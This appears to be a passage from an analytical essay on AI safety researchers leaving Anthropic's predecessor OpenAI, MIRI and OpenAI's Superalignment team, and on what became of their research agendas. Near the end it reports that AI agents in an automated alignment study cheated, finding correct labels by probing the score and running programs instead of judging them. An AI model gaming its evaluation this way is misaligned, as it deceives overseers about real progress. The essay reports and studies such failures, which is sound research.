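The two sides disagreed about how much of the organization should revolve around safety. The memo's 75/25 mix can serve as θ in the previous section's model of spin-offs. Amodei's best guess was 75 percent public good, and he thought OpenAI was moving the other way after the Microsoft deal. This is a disagreement about priorities, and it affects research mainly through who gets staff and computing power.

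Some of what people call the "safety" dispute was not about research. Amodei cared about the merge-and-assist clause, for example, because he feared a race to AGI. That made it a safety issue, but the disagreement was over what OpenAI would do about a competitor and who could stop it, rather than over anything to be tested by experiment.

Amodei's conditions for staying are the most telling evidence, if Hagey and Jin have them right. He asked to report to the board and not to work with Brockman, but did not ask for a larger safety team or more computing power for interpretability. Reporting only to the board would have given him more control over research, so he could have wanted that in order to pursue a different agenda. Avoiding Brockman could not have served that purpose, which suggests that the dispute was partly personal, as do the earlier quarrels over credit and the language project.

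The disagreement over research seems real but secondary. It gave the group a common purpose and a reason to found a laboratory together instead of scattering, but the arguments over Microsoft, control and honesty seem to have made staying impossible. Amodei comes close to conceding this in his 2026 account, somewhat against his interest, since a company that sells itself on safety might prefer its founding dispute to have been about safety alone.

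### What the founders took with them

Anthropic's first research agenda mostly continued work that its founders had begun at OpenAI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's fullest early statement of its strategy, traces several lines of work to before the company's founding.

Scaling laws predict how much a model will improve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked them out in 2019, and the results helped to justify the expense of GPT-3. Anthropic says in a footnote that the group also wanted AI systems that could read and write, because it is easier to experiment with human values on a system that can discuss them. For these researchers, making models more capable was partly a way to create systems they could use for safety research.

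Learning from human feedback had an even longer history. In 2017 Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder, were among the researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind who showed that a system could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. In the version later used for chatbots, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Although the departure divided the researchers, OpenAI also kept this method and used it to train ChatGPT.

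Interpretability research moved more completely from OpenAI to Anthropic. Before founding or joining Anthropic, some of its team had found parts of image-recognition models that they could understand as small circuits, each with an identifiable function. Chris Olah, the best-known researcher in this area, left OpenAI for Anthropic, where the group extended the approach to small language models. OpenAI later published more interpretability research, but it lost much of its expertise in the subject in the split.

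The clearest addition was Constitutional AI. As Amodei described it to Fortune, developers write down a set of principles and ask a model to complete a task. Another copy of the model judges whether the answer follows the principles, and training then adjusts the first model accordingly. This replaces many individual human ratings with a written standard that outsiders can read. The method grew directly out of earlier work on human feedback, and Anthropic wrote that it would have been impossible without that work.

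Anthropic carried over staff as well as research from OpenAI. In June 2021, AI Business found only one publicly listed employee who had not worked there (*Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). An Anthropic job advertisement described "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and contrasted this with work on smaller, more specific puzzles. The founders had left partly so that they would no longer have to defend their approach as one bet among several, and they deliberately recruited people who would conform to it.

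Anthropic's founders could start a new laboratory because they found investors who already took AI safety seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first funding round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were major donors to AI safety work. The company was registered in Delaware as a for-profit "public benefit corporation", which must tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit. AI Business pointed out that nobody audits this claim.

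### The portfolio of 2023

Two years later Anthropic published the reasoning behind its agenda. Its central claim was that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some methods, including debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would have to come from large models. Anthropic argued that access through another company's product was not enough, because interpretability and training experiments require control of the model.

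If that is right, it explains why the founders did not become independent researchers or start a small institute. Their agenda was one of the hardest in the field to continue after leaving, because it required them to build another frontier laboratory. Someone who thinks that smaller models or pure theory would teach almost as much will see the decision as an expensive way to add a competitor.

Anthropic listed six research directions. One was scalable oversight. Another was interpretability, which the company hoped would one day let people audit a model much as programmers review code. A third was process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve, instead of for reaching a result. A fourth was research on generalization, which traces a model's behavior to its training data to find out whether a worrying answer repeats something in the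 data or reflects a lasting tendency. A fifth was testing for dangerous failure modes, which involves deliberately training traits such as deception into small, harmless models to study them. The sixth was work on societal impacts, which measures effects such as bias and misuse.

Anthropic called its approach a portfolio because it did not know how hard making AI safe would be. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In an intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In a pessimistic one, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn others.

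The research directions support each other. Suppose scalable oversight and process-oriented learning both seem to succeed, and a model passes even very hard tests. The model could be safe, or it could be deceptive enough to appear safe. Anthropic thought these two cases would be nearly impossible to tell apart with other approaches, but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. A laboratory that believes this has a reason to fund interpretability even if the work produces nothing useful for years.

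The six directions are more varied than the 2021 job advertisement implied, but they all rest on the assumption that the way to learn about safety is to experiment on neural networks, mostly large ones. Anthropic left some room for theory but expected empirical work to matter most. A researcher in agent foundations would have found little to join, and would probably have said the same of OpenAI.

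### Whether Anthropic has drifted back towards OpenAI

Critics, including some who welcomed Anthropic at first, argue that it has become the kind of company its founders left. Their most serious complaint is about the pace of development. Some early backers say they understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not release models more advanced than those already public. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after competitors had narrowed the gap. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its rivals, and it has continued to release leading models. Critics also say that Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and dropped them only after the scandal over OpenAI's exit terms.

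Matuschak made a more general criticism of the 2023 statement in *Anthropic*, soon after the statement appeared. He objected that the company had said nothing about incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. If Anthropic meant to resist that pressure, he wrote, it needed to explain how. This is slightly unfair, since Anthropic did acknowledge in the statement that safety research on frontier models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it offered little beyond a promise to balance the research against that risk, and did not explain why the people responsible would stay impartial once they were rich.

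Commercial pressure has since grown much stronger. In June 2026 Amodei told Chang that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter and that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving toward stock market listings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

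His first defense is that training frontier models is very expensive, so a laboratory that needs them for its research also needs a business, and the founders chose one that would conflict least with their values. In his view, consumer products reward companies for holding people's attention, whereas business customers pay for usefulness and trust. He also argues for a "race to the top", in which a successful company that behaves well inspires some rivals to copy it and embarrasses others into doing so. His example is interpretability, which he says Google's AI researchers took up after Anthropic did.

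Amodei also points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. According to the summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off access to its models in China, and had suffered commercially by withholding its Mythos model from public release because of the risk of cyberattacks. These decisions are better evidence than statements of principle, though the cost estimates are the company's own.

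Part of the critics' case is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's founders never promised to avoid commercial work. When they announced their first funding, Amodei said that they wanted to build and deploy more capable systems, and that they would concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Even in his memo, he allotted a quarter of the ideal company to the market. The evidence for the promise about the frontier is largely recollections of private conversations, and some employees have described it as a priority at the time rather than a commitment.

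In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up their progress. Selling the best model on the market also speeds up progress, because it shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to catch up. The company may have good reasons for changing its mind, but its pride in a large lead is hard to reconcile with its caution in 2022.

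Checking Anthropic against its founder's own ratio cannot settle the matter, because Hagey and Jin do not say whether the 75 percent referred to staff, spending, computing power or something less tangible, and because much of the work serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to be honest is safety research that also makes the model easier to sell.

The charge of drift fits the business much better than the research. Anthropic's business has come to resemble OpenAI's in its products, investors and need to keep up at the frontier. Its research agenda was much closer to OpenAI's from the start, because the founders had developed most of it there.

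## Losing a home when an organization changes course: MIRI, 2017–2024

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with a research agenda they could continue elsewhere and investors who would fund it. The members of the Agent Foundations team who left MIRI in 2024 had an agenda but no such backing, and they did not choose to leave. MIRI's leaders had changed their minds about which research was worth doing, as they had several times before.

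Two people largely set MIRI's direction: Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, and Nate Soares, its executive director for most of this period.

### Agent foundations and the machine-learning agenda

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, on agent foundations. Its researchers wanted mathematics that could describe a real AI system, which would be part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. The system would also have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against each other. Simple models of decision-making instead place the decision-maker outside the situation, like a chess player looking down at a board.

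In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In his example, even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but later mathematicians worked out concepts that a student can now learn. MIRI hoped its theorems would let engineers see the problem clearly before anyone built a dangerous system, though it did not expect them to tell engineers how to build a safe one.

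In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which brought its work closer to the machine learning of the day. MIRI explained the reasoning behind this kind of work in its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, writing that the sooner AGI arrives, the more likely it is to resemble existing machine-learning systems.

The new agenda made little progress. MIRI graded its own progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and put most of the machine-learning work under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted a 3 for each in 2016 and recorded a 1 and a 2. Work on logical uncertainty, which belonged to agent foundations, got a 5. Because these grades are self-assessments, they are better evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought of the two agendas than of which had made more progress.

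MIRI explained in its *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the machine-learning agenda because the work seemed less obviously tractable than its other research, though it still thought the problems highly important. MIRI may never have shifted very far toward machine learning. An outside reviewer, writing in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, had considered the shift a mistake when MIRI announced it, but found that most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations.

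### The research push that "largely failed"

By the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI would probably come sooner than they had thought. They pointed to growing investment and to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go using what MIRI regarded as existing techniques. The staff did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But the change in their views led them to start a new line of research that relied much more on programming.

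Soares described its aims the following year. Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which improves a system's performance by adjusting the numbers inside it little by little. Nobody designs the resulting system in detail, and it is hard to interpret. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but understandable from the start, even if it was no faster or cheaper. MIRI's researchers also looked for parts of cognition that they could make fully transparent, and they tested some alignment problems in software.

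MIRI could afford to pursue the new directions in addition to the old one because it raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, helped by a boom in cryptocurrency. The new directions were also easier to hire for, since good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that none of those involved expected the research "to die soon".

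MIRI kept most of the results secret. It feared that some of them might help others build AGI sooner, and it wanted to spare researchers from weighing that risk each time they found something.

About two years after his optimistic account, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether they had executed it badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because progress was too slow. Soares argued that if AGI was coming soon, a project that moved too slowly was not worth continuing, even if it might have worked eventually.

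MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own approach and remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen. They expected that whatever they tried next would not resemble what was popular elsewhere.

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave a personal view that the push was "absolutely the right bet" and had resulted in essentially nothing. The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021 but probably meant the same push. Outsiders cannot test that judgment because MIRI published so little of the technical work. The secrecy also meant that other researchers could not easily continue the project after MIRI stopped.

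### Who left before 2024

People left MIRI around the time of each change of direction, but the evidence that the research agenda explains all of these departures is weaker than it looks.

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, having chosen it over a better-paid machine-learning job at Google. Years later she described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in the same social circle). She enjoyed the mathematics and thinks she did some of her best research there. She disagreed with MIRI about when AGI would arrive and how much researchers should keep secret. She recalls that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on and had to go through an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. By her account, people put a lot of effort into persuading her that AGI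 was coming soon, and discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when it would arrive.

These are one person's recollections of a painful period, and MIRI's leaders might describe the same conversations differently. Her recollections show that she disagreed with the institution before she left, but they don't establish why she left, and the disagreement they describe was not about which mathematics to do.

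MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting the arrival of four full-time researchers and the departures of Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire. In its later review of the year, MIRI wrote that the people working on the machine-learning agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms". It did not name them, but the timing suggests they were Taylor and LaVictoire.

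The newsletter suggests that MIRI's priorities changed at least partly because the researchers had left, although the later review could easily be read as saying that they left because MIRI dropped their agenda. Taylor also had other work at MIRI. In the spring of 2017 she was studying, with her colleagues Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, how an idealized reasoning procedure could give rise to parts with goals of their own.

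Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger were both at MIRI in 2020. Shlegeris went on to co-found Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does experimental safety research, and Hubinger moved to Anthropic. Neither seems to have published his reasons for leaving. MIRI wrote in December 2020 that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them, but it didn't name them, so it is unclear whether Shlegeris was one of them.

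Hubinger's case suggests that people at MIRI could disagree without leaving. Much of the work he published there in 2020 was about "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI systems safe when developers build them with roughly today's methods. He compared 11 proposals of this kind and devised two variants of debate. MIRI's research leaders had little hope for most such proposals, but they paid him to study them and listed the results among the year's highlights.

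### Room for work the leaders doubted

MIRI usually pursued several lines of research at once. Agent foundations work continued throughout the push of 2017 to 2020, although the leaders put most of their own effort elsewhere. The lines also overlapped. In a 2018 fundraising post, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on inner alignment by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others alongside its agent foundations work. Inner alignment is the problem that a trained system may end up pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on.

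In 2020 MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work that year, both from outside the project that had just failed. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

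This variety had limits. MIRI had long hired people whose taste in research closely matched its own, and it relaxed that requirement only somewhat for the new engineering work. Soares warned applicants that if they were not excited by MIRI's earlier theory, they probably would not like the newer research either. MIRI hosted a range of approaches to becoming less confused about AI, but someone who wanted to make existing systems more robust would have had to go elsewhere.

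MIRI tolerated different approaches partly because it had money and partly because it was uncertain. In December 2020 it said it might become "a home to diverse research approaches", because it was less sure than before how best to attack the problem. For the next two years its leaders had no favorite plan, so researchers who followed their own ideas were not competing with one. MIRI also scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in that period while it reconsidered its strategy.

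That changed when the leaders decided to put other work ahead of alignment research. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, explained in April 2024 that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, took over as chief executive and Soares became president. MIRI was hiring communications staff and starting a team to work on the technical side of AI regulation.

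The leaders' pessimism had also changed. In 2020 they did not know which research would work, so they had reason to support several kinds. By 2024 they thought that very little research could work in the time available, which gave them much less reason to do so.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

Stewart also wrote in the April newsletter that MIRI was continuing to support various technical research programs. Two months later, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would be "parting ways" with it at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough, and had turned to other priorities.

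According to the announcement, senior leaders considered keeping a connection with the team by moving it to different research or through fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, the team would have become an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding. MIRI mentioned the research group AI Impacts as a similar arrangement. The leaders decided that separation made the most sense, but MIRI did not explain in the announcement why they rejected either alternative. MIRI described the team's work as "stellar".

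In August, one of those members, Abram Demski (2024), wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had not yet secured funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process at MIRI, and later on applying for grants and looking for work.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts, though they differ in tone. MIRI wrote that its senior leaders had considered the options and made the decision, which is consistent with Demski's description. MIRI also accurately announced that the researchers would continue independently, but it didn't mention that at least one of them had no income lined up.

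This was closer to a dismissal than an exit, although the researchers did leave MIRI and continue their agenda outside it. People who exit normally choose to, even when they leave to continue work their employer has abandoned. The Agent Foundations team had, in effect, already weighed the disagreement against the disadvantages of leaving, and stayed. Its members could work for years under leaders who put their main hopes elsewhere because MIRI still paid them to do the research they believed in. In 2024 the leaders withdrew that option, and the researchers had to leave whether or not they thought the disagreement justified it.

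They had also used voice, Hirschman's term for arguing from within. Demski spent months in the decision process, but this did not save the team. Its members had little bargaining power, because threatening to resign does not work on managers who have already decided they can do without the team.

Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. According to a summary of its 2024 update, it ended that year with enough reserves for about two more years.

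### What became of the researchers and their work

Demski decided to continue roughly the same work after several people inside and outside MIRI told him that this seemed better than switching to something else. His main program, on "tiling agents", studies when an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. The successor may be more intelligent than its maker, in which case the maker cannot predict its behavior in detail and has to trust it on general grounds. Demski hopes that people could also use the conditions for such trust to judge when they can justifiably trust an AI system.

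Demski's first source of money was Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments. One reader pointed out that to make a salary he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered, and others urged him to ask for more. When he added a $500 level, somebody promptly signed up. He did not expect Patreon to become his main income, but he liked the idea of support from people who already valued the work, because he would not have to justify it regularly in grant applications.

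Leaving MIRI also let him work more openly. In his August post he wrote that highly secretive research had left him somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if researchers found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research by removing feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. He planned to publish more and had begun to hold some of his research calls in public. The field could benefit more from his work this way, even if he had less time for research.

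The team did not re-form elsewhere. The closest thing to a successor is the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund granted it $79,000 in 2025, about 1.4 percent of what MIRI expected to spend in 2024. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first funding round. Former members were still mostly applying for funding individually.

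In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, a month-long retreat for thirty people. Its organizers argue in *AFFINE a retrospective* that funders and training programs reward work that produces visible results within months, which steers newcomers away from the hardest conceptual problems. They therefore told participants not to work on anything they could make much progress on in a month. Demski gave a talk by video link on the ways a measure can stop being useful once someone optimizes for it, and he and Kosoy were both mentors.

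Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. That is evidence that they enjoyed it and found it stimulating, but a month of discussion cannot replace several salaried mathematicians. AFFINE's funding request on Manifund, *AFFINE event prep*, describes plans for a second seminar in January, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that would create and support research organizations.

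Demski was still doing research in 2026, now with help from AI. He told the organizers that with Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". The published results of MIRI's theorists remain available for others to build on, unlike most of the work from the secret push. The clearest losses are a shared employer, the security to work on a problem for years without showing results to a funder, and the months taken up by negotiations and applications.

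### Whether MIRI should have kept the team

The argument for concentrating on policy starts from the leaders' view that AGI may be a few years away while the research needs decades. In that case, even excellent research will arrive too late, but a halt to AI development would help whether or not any particular theory turned out to be right. In an organization of a few dozen people at most, a project the leaders no longer believe in can also take up much of their attention. The MIRI employee who looked back on its past bets similarly concluded that projects hardly have a chance unless someone with a clear vision owns them. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored this team, no longer believed in it by 2024.

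The researchers may also have benefited from independence, since they could choose their own problems and control their own budgets. A funder who likes agent foundations but dislikes MIRI's call for a worldwide halt can now support the research alone.

The best argument for keeping the team comes from the new strategy itself. A halt only buys time, and somebody has to use the time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a long halt, and that agent foundations would solve the problem 20 percent of the time with a halt and 1 percent of the time without one. The overall chance of success by this route is then

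0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029

or 2.9 percent. Doubling the chance of a halt raises this to 4.8 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that success in policy would make the research more valuable. If nobody does the research, this route contributes nothing, however long the halt lasts.

MIRI could answer that the research can wait until there is a halt, but the few people able to do it might well take other jobs in the meantime. The answer would be more convincing for research that many people can do. Agent foundations accounts for very little of what researchers present at the main AI conferences, and Soares himself had described the mathematicians who could do it as an unusual breed.

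The leaders' record is another reason for caution. In 2018 they had high hopes for a project that they gave up two years later, while the MIRI employee, in the retrospective, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The leaders had recently been wrong about which of their own projects would last, so they had some reason to keep a cheap alternative going. Still, the failure of one ambitious project does not make someone a poor judge of research, and good theory can come too late to be useful.

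If Soares and Yudkowsky were right about how little time was left, they had good reason to move their own effort and most of MIRI's budget into policy. Their beliefs explain much less about the rejection of fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have relied on money raised for it and the leaders would not have needed any hope in the research. Sponsorship would still have required some administrative work from MIRI, and either side might have worried about being associated with the other. Unless we know how much those concerns mattered, it is hard to see why the team had to lose its institutional home as well as its sponsors.

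## Taking an agenda to another employer: the OpenAI departures of 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment safety team. Before the end of the month, one of the team's two leaders had joined Anthropic, where he set up a team with nearly the same agenda. The other leader founded a company, and some of the others who left OpenAI that year went to work outside the AI laboratories. MIRI's Agent Foundations team was smaller and less well known, and its members had no new employer waiting when the team lost its place at MIRI in June.

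### What the Superalignment team was for

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, who had worked with Dario Amodei on the 2017 research into learning from human feedback. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. They expected training that relies on human feedback to fail once models were much smarter than the people judging them.

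They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use a great deal of computing power to have it do the research they didn't do themselves. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the host described the first step as building a "trustworthy" researcher of this kind. Making it trustworthy is most of the difficulty, because a large amount of research is no help if nobody can tell whether it is sound.

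To train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team would have other AI systems help evaluate its work. It would also study how models generalize from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behavior and for suspicious structures inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught the worst cases. Sutskever and Leike would count the problem as solved only if they could also convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it was, which is difficult because the field agrees on so little.

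OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years. It was unclear whether other teams' computing power would count, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected others to contribute. The promise also covered only a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity later tripled, that amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

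### The missing computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to that amount. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" capacity, but the sources said that managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

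One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months, though it is hard to see how the company still meant to keep it.

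Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned within days, but another said it dated from the team's first days. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire Altman and never came back to work. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power.

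Klepper and Thompson's model suggests why his absence mattered so much. The team's weight in OpenAI's decisions fell, and that was enough to widen the gap even if nobody on the team changed their mind about research. The same thing happened to the dissenter in the earlier example, whose new boss stopped listening.

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

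### A dispute about priorities

Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X. In one, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over its "core priorities" and that they had finally reached a breaking point. His team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a day-by-day timeline, quotes his list of neglected subjects, which includes security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact as well as alignment.

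Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, who led the team with him, publicly criticized the company the same week. Under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, departing employees who criticized the company could still lose their equity, so Leike's criticism is better evidence of his beliefs than Sutskever's praise is of Sutskever's.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied by thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe.

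Leike and OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, all wanted empirical work. They differed mainly over how much of it should serve the next release and how much should prepare for systems well beyond it. Leike and Sutskever had called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and planned to study much of it on existing models. The Superalignment team's best-known paper, from December 2023, reported experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

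If OpenAI had given the team its full 20 percent, Leike's complaint about computing power would have disappeared, but his other complaints, such as those about security and confidentiality, would have remained. He gave no sign of wanting to use the computing power for anything other than the 2023 plan. The dispute was about the whole company's priorities, which affected him most directly through his team's budget. In public, at least, neither side argued that the team's methods could not work.

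A researcher in that position needs an employer who will fund the same work. If one already exists, the researcher has no particular reason to found an organization.

### The agenda at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. He announced that his new team would "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024) and work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

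One common form of scalable oversight uses AI to help people check AI. A critic model might read a long program and point to a suspected bug, which a human reviewer then checks. This helps whenever confirming a fault is easier than finding it.

In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a larger model on those labels. The larger model may simply copy the mistakes, but it may also already know enough to grasp what its teacher was getting at and do better than the teacher. The small model stands in for people supervising a superintelligence. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

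(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that scores 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose methods, run the experiments and analyze the results. This work depends on the other two lines of work, because people would have to supervise the agents even if the agents became the better researchers.

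Leike's move did not give the field a new agenda. Anthropic already worked on scalable oversight, and Bowman's co-authors on the 2022 experiment included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who became Leike's manager. Data Phoenix relayed a report that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would move into Leike's team. Weak-to-strong generalization and the plan for an automated researcher came more from OpenAI. At least one of Leike's co-authors on the December 2023 paper, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also went to Anthropic.

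The move looks more like Omnichrome's rescue of the lasers Xerox had given up. OpenAI had scattered the people carrying out the plan, and Anthropic gave the plan a team and a leader again. But the move also brought together researchers who already agreed. Before May 2024, the two rival laboratories each had a group dedicated to working out how to supervise systems smarter than people. Afterwards, at least for a time, Anthropic had a larger group and OpenAI had reassigned its own. This concentrated the agenda without making the field more pluralistic.

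### What the work has produced since

The 2023 plan came closest to being tested in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, set AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the project as a way to scale up scalable oversight, so the project drew on all three lines of work that Leike had announced.

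Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Their best result recovered 23 percent of the gap between the small model and the large one. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings in a forum. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

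The agents' methods carried over only partly to other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly and that a richer way of asking would work better, but they had not yet tested this.

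The agents also cheated. Some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others were supposed to judge computer programs by learning from the weaker model, but ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, even though the project was about supervising systems smarter than their supervisors.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader study. It continues the same line of research and shares two authors with the April project, but its link to Leike's team is indirect. Leike is not an author, and the listed affiliations do not place the study in his team. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship program, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley. The three had first published the study on Anthropic's alignment blog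 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence less well.

Chen and colleagues chose ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to do something harmful). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train that failure out of a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

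The agents tried to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which lowers the score sharply if a method neglects any benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent, while closing 80 percent of one and none of the other gives zero.

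For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in nearly all tests with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

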